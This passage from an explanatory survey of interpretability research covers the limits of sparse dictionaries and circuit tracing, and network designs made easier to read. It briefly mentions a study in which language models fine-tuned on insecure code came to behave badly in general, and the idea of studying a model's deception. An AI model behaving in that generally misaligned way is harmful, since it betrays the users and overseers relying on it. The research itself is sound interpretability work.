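Dictionaries failed to reproduce up to 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations and about 15% in the Gemma layer's. Some of the missing variance probably comes from rare features, but adding latents to find them gives diminishing returns. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary for Sonnet had 32 times as many latents as their smallest, but only about 11 times as many in use. Better training might reduce the number of unused latents.

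Other parts of the remainder may not be sums of a few directions. A dictionary represents each feature as one direction with a strength, but the networks that add on a clock place numbers around a circle. Twelve latents, one for each hour, could reproduce this circle exactly, and each would have a sensible label, such as "three o'clock". But a reader could not tell from the labels that the network adds hours by adding angles. They would have to compare the directions and notice that those for neighbouring hours have a cosine similarity of 0.87.

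Dictionary learning can also split a single feature into many latents when the feature varies continuously around a circle. With twelve evenly spaced latents and only one active at a time, the average squared error is about 2.3% of the vector's squared length. With 24 latents it falls to about 0.6%. The objective therefore rewards adding more latents, even though none of them is a basic part of the network's computation.

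*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders and studied each group as a whole. It found circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year in language models. Dictionaries can therefore help find curved features, as long as researchers don't assume that every latent is a separate feature.

### Following a computation through the latents

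Gaps in a dictionary matter more when researchers try to trace a whole computation. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), from Anthropic, replaces a model's MLP layers with a transcoder whose latents can write to several later layers. For one prompt, it keeps the original model's attention patterns fixed and calculates how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the output. The transcoder doesn't reproduce the layers perfectly, so each layer gets an error term to make up the difference for that prompt.

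The error terms keep the output correct, but nobody can say what they represent or what caused them. When the researchers weighted all the paths from the input to the output by their strength, 39% of the influence ran through error terms. Small errors in individual layers can add up to this much. If 5% of the influence went through an error term at each step, about 40% would have done so after ten steps.

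A companion report, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), says that the method gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The published examples come mainly from that quarter, so they are a poor guide to how well the method works on an arbitrary prompt. The method also holds the attention patterns fixed, so it does not explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

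The best evidence for the method comes from interventions. When the model correctly gave Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, the trace included latents for Texas. Replacing these with latents for California changed the output to "Sacramento". This confirms an intermediate step that appears in neither the question nor the answer, though much of the rest of the computation remains unexplained.

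### Is superposition wrong, or only the method?

Most of these failures are not evidence against superposition. Absorption occurred in a toy model that had no superposition, with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. The artificial data with 3,200 features had superposition by design, and three types of autoencoder still failed to find the features.

Makelov and colleagues found more direct evidence in a real network by using labels to build a second dictionary for the Mary-and-John task. They computed a direction for each name in each role, and for each order of the names, by averaging the activations of all sentences with that property and subtracting the overall average. Three of these directions were enough to approximate an activation well. When they changed a name by subtracting one direction and adding another, the model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time as when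 they replaced the whole activation.

That dictionary has about 500 directions in a space of 64 dimensions. So for this task, the activations are close to sums of a few overlapping directions. The autoencoders missed many of the dictionary's directions because they had to learn them without labels. This result comes from only one task in one small model, and the researchers already knew which properties to label.

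Curved features count against the assumption that each feature has a single direction. Such features, and any part of the remainder that turned out to be neither sparse nor noise, would limit how much of a network the simple model of superposition describes, and better training of the autoencoder would not remove that limit.

### Where dictionaries remain useful

When people already know what they are looking for and have labelled examples, simpler methods often work better than dictionary learning. Linear probes detected first letters more accurately than any of the dictionaries. *AxBench* (2025) found that simple baselines also did better than sparse autoencoders at steering language models. That year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of its autoencoder work after negative results on practical tasks.

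Dictionaries are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied why language models trained further on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can start to behave badly in general. It compared how active each latent was before and after this training and found a "toxic persona" latent that strongly controlled the effect.

Even the imperfect dictionaries for GPT-2 small gave a largely accurate picture of how the model does the Mary-and-John task. Makelov and colleagues found that the kinds of latent in each attention head matched the role earlier work had established for that head. Keeping only the latents with good descriptions often preserved much of the model's performance. They also noticed new details, including one head with many latents for the gender associated with a name.

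How good a dictionary has to be depends on the claim it supports. Shi and colleagues rank such claims, from saying that a feature is present in the activations to explaining the network's computation. A latent can suggest a useful experiment even if it has exceptions and disappears when the random seed changes. A claim that a network contains no trace of a concept is much harder to support, because a dictionary may lack a latent for a concept that the network uses.

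## What it costs to train networks that are easier to read

Dictionary learning starts from a trained network. Researchers can instead change the architecture or training to make the network easier to read from the start. Doing so also tests why ordinary networks are hard to read. If a readable network predicts just as well with the same amount of computation, ordinary networks are hard to read only because of how people happen to train them. If it predicts worse, or needs more computation to predict as well, ordinary networks are hard to read partly because of what makes them perform well.

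Rewarding neurons for responding to a single class made image classifiers less accurate, but that was only one crude way to make a network easier to read.

### Making neurons compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the nonlinear function in the MLP layers of language models. Many transformers use GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, which multiplies each value by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that value. In the replacement, called SoLU, the multiplier also depends on the other neurons in the layer:

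SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and the largest numbers get by far the largest shares. Large values therefore suppress small ones:

| Before SoLU | After SoLU |
|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02) |

The first two vectors both have length 4 before SoLU. The one that lies along a single neuron keeps almost all of its length, while the one spread over four neurons loses three-quarters of it. Training can avoid this loss by giving a feature its own neuron.

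The SoLU activation function alone made neurons much more readable, but it reduced performance to that of ordinary models 30–50% smaller, with a greater drop in larger models. Adding LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's output to a standard size, brought the test loss back to about that of ordinary models. In blinded tests, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%, although the gain was smaller in the largest models.

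This improvement may have a drawback, because LayerNorm can restore some of what SoLU suppresses. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the values and divides by their standard deviation, which removes differences in overall size. SoLU turns (4, 4, 0, 0) into about (2, 2, 0, 0), and (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0). LayerNorm then turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1). So a feature that SoLU has shrunk because it is spread over several neurons can still reach the next layer at full size. The raters saw the activations before LayerNorm, where such a feature would be small and easy to overlook.

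Elhage and colleagues found theoretical and experimental evidence that SoLU hides some features in this way, making them even harder to interpret than before. They still considered SoLU worthwhile because people could understand more neurons. The 30–50% figure may be closer to the true loss from removing the mixing, but badly scaled activations, which LayerNorm also corrects, could have caused part of it.

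### Setting most weights to zero

Bricken and colleagues gave up on making activations sparse during training because the neurons still mixed features. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made the weights sparse instead in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so the model can't easily spread one feature over many coordinates.

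After every training step, the procedure keeps the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix had four weights and could keep two, (0.9, −0.5, 0.2, 0.1) would become (0.9, −0.5, 0, 0). The optimiser still calculates gradients for the zero weights, so one of them can return if a later step moves it further from zero than a surviving weight. Training starts with all the weights and gradually lowers the number it keeps, usually over the first half of the run.

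The models' activations are also mildly sparse, with about one in four nonzero. Most of the models also include a dense table that gives each possible next token a score based only on the current token. This table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

### Finding a circuit by pruning

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. In every task, the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For example, it has to decide whether text that opened with a double quotation mark should close with a double or a single one.

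The nodes of these circuits are neurons, the individual channels of attention heads, and the points where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. The edges are the nonzero weights between them. The search gives each node a switch. If the switch is off, the node's activation stays fixed at its average over the training text. With the model's own weights frozen, a second round of training adjusts the switches to lower

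task loss + k × number of nodes switched on

where k sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. A switch that is only ever on or off has no useful gradient, so the procedure borrows the gradient of a smooth curve that rises from off to on. The researchers usually looked for circuits with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

At the same loss on the training text, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of dense models, in which almost all weights are nonzero. When the researchers removed only the circuit for a task, performance on that task fell sharply.

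Fixing the unused nodes at their average values is a fairly lenient test. A stricter test, which gives them values from randomly chosen passages of text, was much harder to pass in early experiments. The smaller circuits are therefore good evidence that sparse models keep tasks more separate, but weaker evidence that each circuit describes everything the model does on its task.

### A circuit that closes quotation marks

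The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for both single and double opening marks, so it detects quotation marks. A second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so it distinguishes the two.

An attention head in a later layer completes the computation. It uses the first neuron to select a position and copies the second neuron's value from there. A positive value raises the score of the double closing quote, and a negative value raises the score of the single one.

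These two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The researchers are optimistic that someone could find a circuit with so few connections without knowing the task in advance. Some of the nodes they examined have the same meaning across all the training text, but others also respond to unrelated things.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and another checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. This suggests that a long nested list could fool the model into treating it as flat, since two open brackets among 40 tokens give an average of only 0.05, while one among 10 gives 0.1. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

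Predicting a new error is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of familiar examples. But the researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They doubt that anyone could trace the other two without examples of the task.

### Can people describe single weights?

Circuits describe what weights do on a chosen task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for descriptions of single weights that hold across all of a model's text. They set each sampled weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote 100 candidate descriptions of those places as short programs, which might check, for example, whether the previous token is a quotation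 mark.

A good description should cover the places where the weight matters and exclude those where it doesn't. Suppose setting a weight to zero everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the description applies reduces the increase to 0.0002, the description accounts for 80% of the effect. If restoring it only everywhere else reduces the increase to 0.0009, those other places account for 10%. The score is the lower of 80% and 90% (100% minus 10%), so it is 80%. A weight passes if it scores at least 75% and its description applies to no more than half of all tokens.

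The researchers then tested the best descriptions on ten new samples of text and counted only the weights that passed reliably:

| Model | Pass on the original text | Pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

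The percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. The first model comes from Gao and colleagues. Drori trained the second in 2026 with a sparse core and a dense output layer, which reduces predictive performance less than making the whole model sparse. One weight in the second model matters mainly near words such as "called", "shouted" and "voice".

The gap between sparse and dense models is large and widened on new text. Part of the gap may arise because few individual weights in a dense model have a large effect, which makes their effects harder to measure and describe. Even in the best model, the descriptions of 85% of the nonzero weights did not pass reliably. A passing description also identifies only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

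### What sparse weights cost

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this is because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying dense matrices. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a processor that also multiplies by the zeros does 1,000 multiplications for each useful one. It could skip the zeros by using its more flexible circuits, but on Nvidia's H100 these are about 16 times slower than the circuits built for dense matrices.

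Gao and colleagues expect better software to make weight-sparse models more efficient, but they think these models can never be as efficient as dense ones, because a chip needs extra space to send each weight to the right place individually. They therefore rule out training the most capable models this way.

Making a network easier to read can also make it perform worse, regardless of the hardware. When the researchers kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, the circuits became smaller but the loss rose. When they instead kept the number of nonzero weights fixed and made the model wider, both the loss and the circuit size fell. A wider model has more possible places for the same number of connections, so each neuron needs fewer of them. But the researchers found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable.

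### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Even if making the best models sparse is too expensive, a sparse model might still help to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model together with small "bridges" to an already trained dense model. Before each attention and MLP layer, one half of a bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half converts them back.

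The bridges have to translate the activations accurately, and the combined model must still predict well when computation switches from one network to the other partway through. For example, if the first two layers run in the dense model and the rest in the sparse one, the output should still match the dense model's.

The researchers then gave the dense model text with an opening double quotation mark. They changed the coordinate in the sparse model that records the type of mark and used a bridge to translate this change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. In a second test, changing a coordinate that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon also moved the dense model's prediction in the expected direction, though less strongly.

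These results show that the bridge found a direction in the dense model that affects the right behaviour, but not that the dense model reaches its answer by the same steps. The dense model also had only four layers. For large models, the researchers suggest building a sparse counterpart for one narrow kind of behaviour, such as deception, which would need much less computation than covering everything the model can do.

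### More neurons with the same number of weights

A constraint that makes a network less mixed can also make it more accurate. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, trained a small network, split each neuron into several, and then continued training. Each new neuron gets a separate share of the old neuron's incoming weights and a copy of its outgoing weights. The copies add a few weights, so the procedure removes the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero weights the same.

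Their clearest example has 32 inputs in eight groups of four, and the network must say whether all four inputs in any group are on. It starts with eight neurons, which have 8 × 32 = 256 incoming weights. After the split, it has 16 neurons with 16 inputs each, which again makes 256. The researchers compared two ways to divide the inputs:

| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Not split | 78.7% |
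| Split at random | 88.7% |
| Split so that each group stays together | 99.4% |

Before the split, every neuron takes input from all eight groups, so training has to use the same neurons for several groups. After the split, each neuron takes input from fewer groups, so fewer groups share it.

A random split can also break up a group. All four of the group's inputs go to the same half of a split neuron about 10% of the time, so all eight neurons break up the group about 43% of the time. This may explain why random splitting helped less. Adding neurons was not enough by itself, because networks whose new neurons had the same number of weights but could share inputs generally did worse than those with separate inputs.

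Kong and colleagues measured mixing from the weights, using almost the same calculation as the earlier one for how much of a dimension each feature gets. If each of the eight groups had a dimension to itself, the total would be 8. In a similar set of shorter training runs, the total was 3.9 without splitting, 6.8 with random splits and 7.0 with splits that kept the groups together. The experiment shows less mixing, but it doesn't directly measure readability because nobody tried to interpret the neurons.

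The gains in accuracy extended to image classifiers but faded as the networks got wider. The following results are for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, which a separate trained network first converted into lists of numbers:

| Neurons before splitting | Not split | Split at random |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.9% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 77.1% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.3% |

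On images, trying to keep related inputs together worked no better than splitting at random, so the method probably didn't find the features the network was using. The gains stayed larger when the number of classes increased along with the number of neurons, which fits the idea that splitting helps when many features compete for few neurons.

In these results, whether a network must give up accuracy to become less mixed depends on what the comparison keeps fixed. In the toy models of Liu and colleagues, more superposition gave a lower loss at a fixed width. When Kong and colleagues instead fixed the number of nonzero weights and let the width grow, less mixing went with higher accuracy. The sparse transformers that improved when they became wider follow the same pattern. But a wider network has to compute and store more activations, and zeros in its weights save little time unless the hardware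 can skip them.

### Experts with a single neuron

An approach that fits existing hardware better is to keep the weights dense but use only a few of them for each token. Many large language models already contain mixture-of-experts layers, in which a gating network picks a few of several MLPs, called experts, to process each token. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, reduced each expert to a single unit and removed its nonlinear function. For an input z, the layer computes

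output = the sum of g × (w_in · z) × w_out over the selected units

where g is the strength the gating network gives a unit, w_in the direction the unit reads, and w_out the direction it writes. For example, a unit with g = 0.5 and w_in · z = 4 adds 2 × w_out. Once the gating network has selected the units, their contributions simply add up, so a person can examine each one separately.

The gating network computes two lists of scores and identifies each unit by one entry from each list, so two lists of 1,000 are enough to choose among a million units without scoring each one separately. In the largest models, fewer than 0.1% of the weights in these layers are active for any one token.

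Schug compared this design with ordinary MLPs and existing mixture-of-experts layers at four equal computing budgets, in models with up to 4 billion parameters. The new layers gave better or competitive predictions at every budget, though even the largest budget was far below the computing used to train commercial models. Surprisingly, adding a nonlinear function (ReLU) to the units made predictions worse, raising the loss by about 0.15 nats per token in a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

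The evidence for readability comes from a much smaller, four-layer model that writes children's stories. Similar words tended to activate similar sets of units. The nearest matches for "dog" in one sentence included other animals, and those for the name "Max" included other names. But the nearest matches for "wore" were not close and had no apparent connection with it. Interventions also showed that the selected units affect how the model recalls facts.

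These examples are promising, but no one rated the units blind or compared the results with an ordinary MLP on the same tests. The design also moves some of the difficulty to the gating network, because a person can follow what the selected units do but still has to explain why it selected them.

### Comparing the methods

Barez and colleagues list further ways to build readability into a network, including sparse attention and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn the shapes of their nonlinear functions. The four methods above differ in what they restrict and in how well researchers have tested the result:

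| Method | What it constrains | Readability gained, and how measured | Performance or compute lost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU with LayerNorm | Neurons in a layer suppress each other | Neurons with a quick, clear interpretation rose from 35% to 60% in blinded ratings | Almost none; without LayerNorm, like a model 30–50% smaller | Language models too large for a single processor |
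| Sparse weights | As few as 1 in 1,000 weights are nonzero | Circuits about 16 times smaller, by number of edges on 20 tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Neuron splitting | Each new neuron gets a separate share of the inputs | Less overlap, calculated from the weights; no human ratings | None at equal nonzero weights, but more neurons to compute | Image classifiers with up to 128 neurons in a layer before splitting |
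| One-unit experts | Few units are active, and each is linear | Similar words activate similar units, judged from examples | None at equal computation | 4 billion parameters for predictions, four layers for readability |

The readability column contains four different measures, so readers can't use it to rank the methods. For example, a small circuit may include nodes that nobody can label, and features may be hidden in the smaller activations of a layer full of labelled neurons. The method that needs the most compute also has the most detailed evidence that people can follow its computations. The one-unit experts use as much compute as ordinary layers, but researchers have only inspected them briefly. A useful next test would be to collect blinded ratings of the experts' units in one of the larger models, since those models already predict well for the compute they use.
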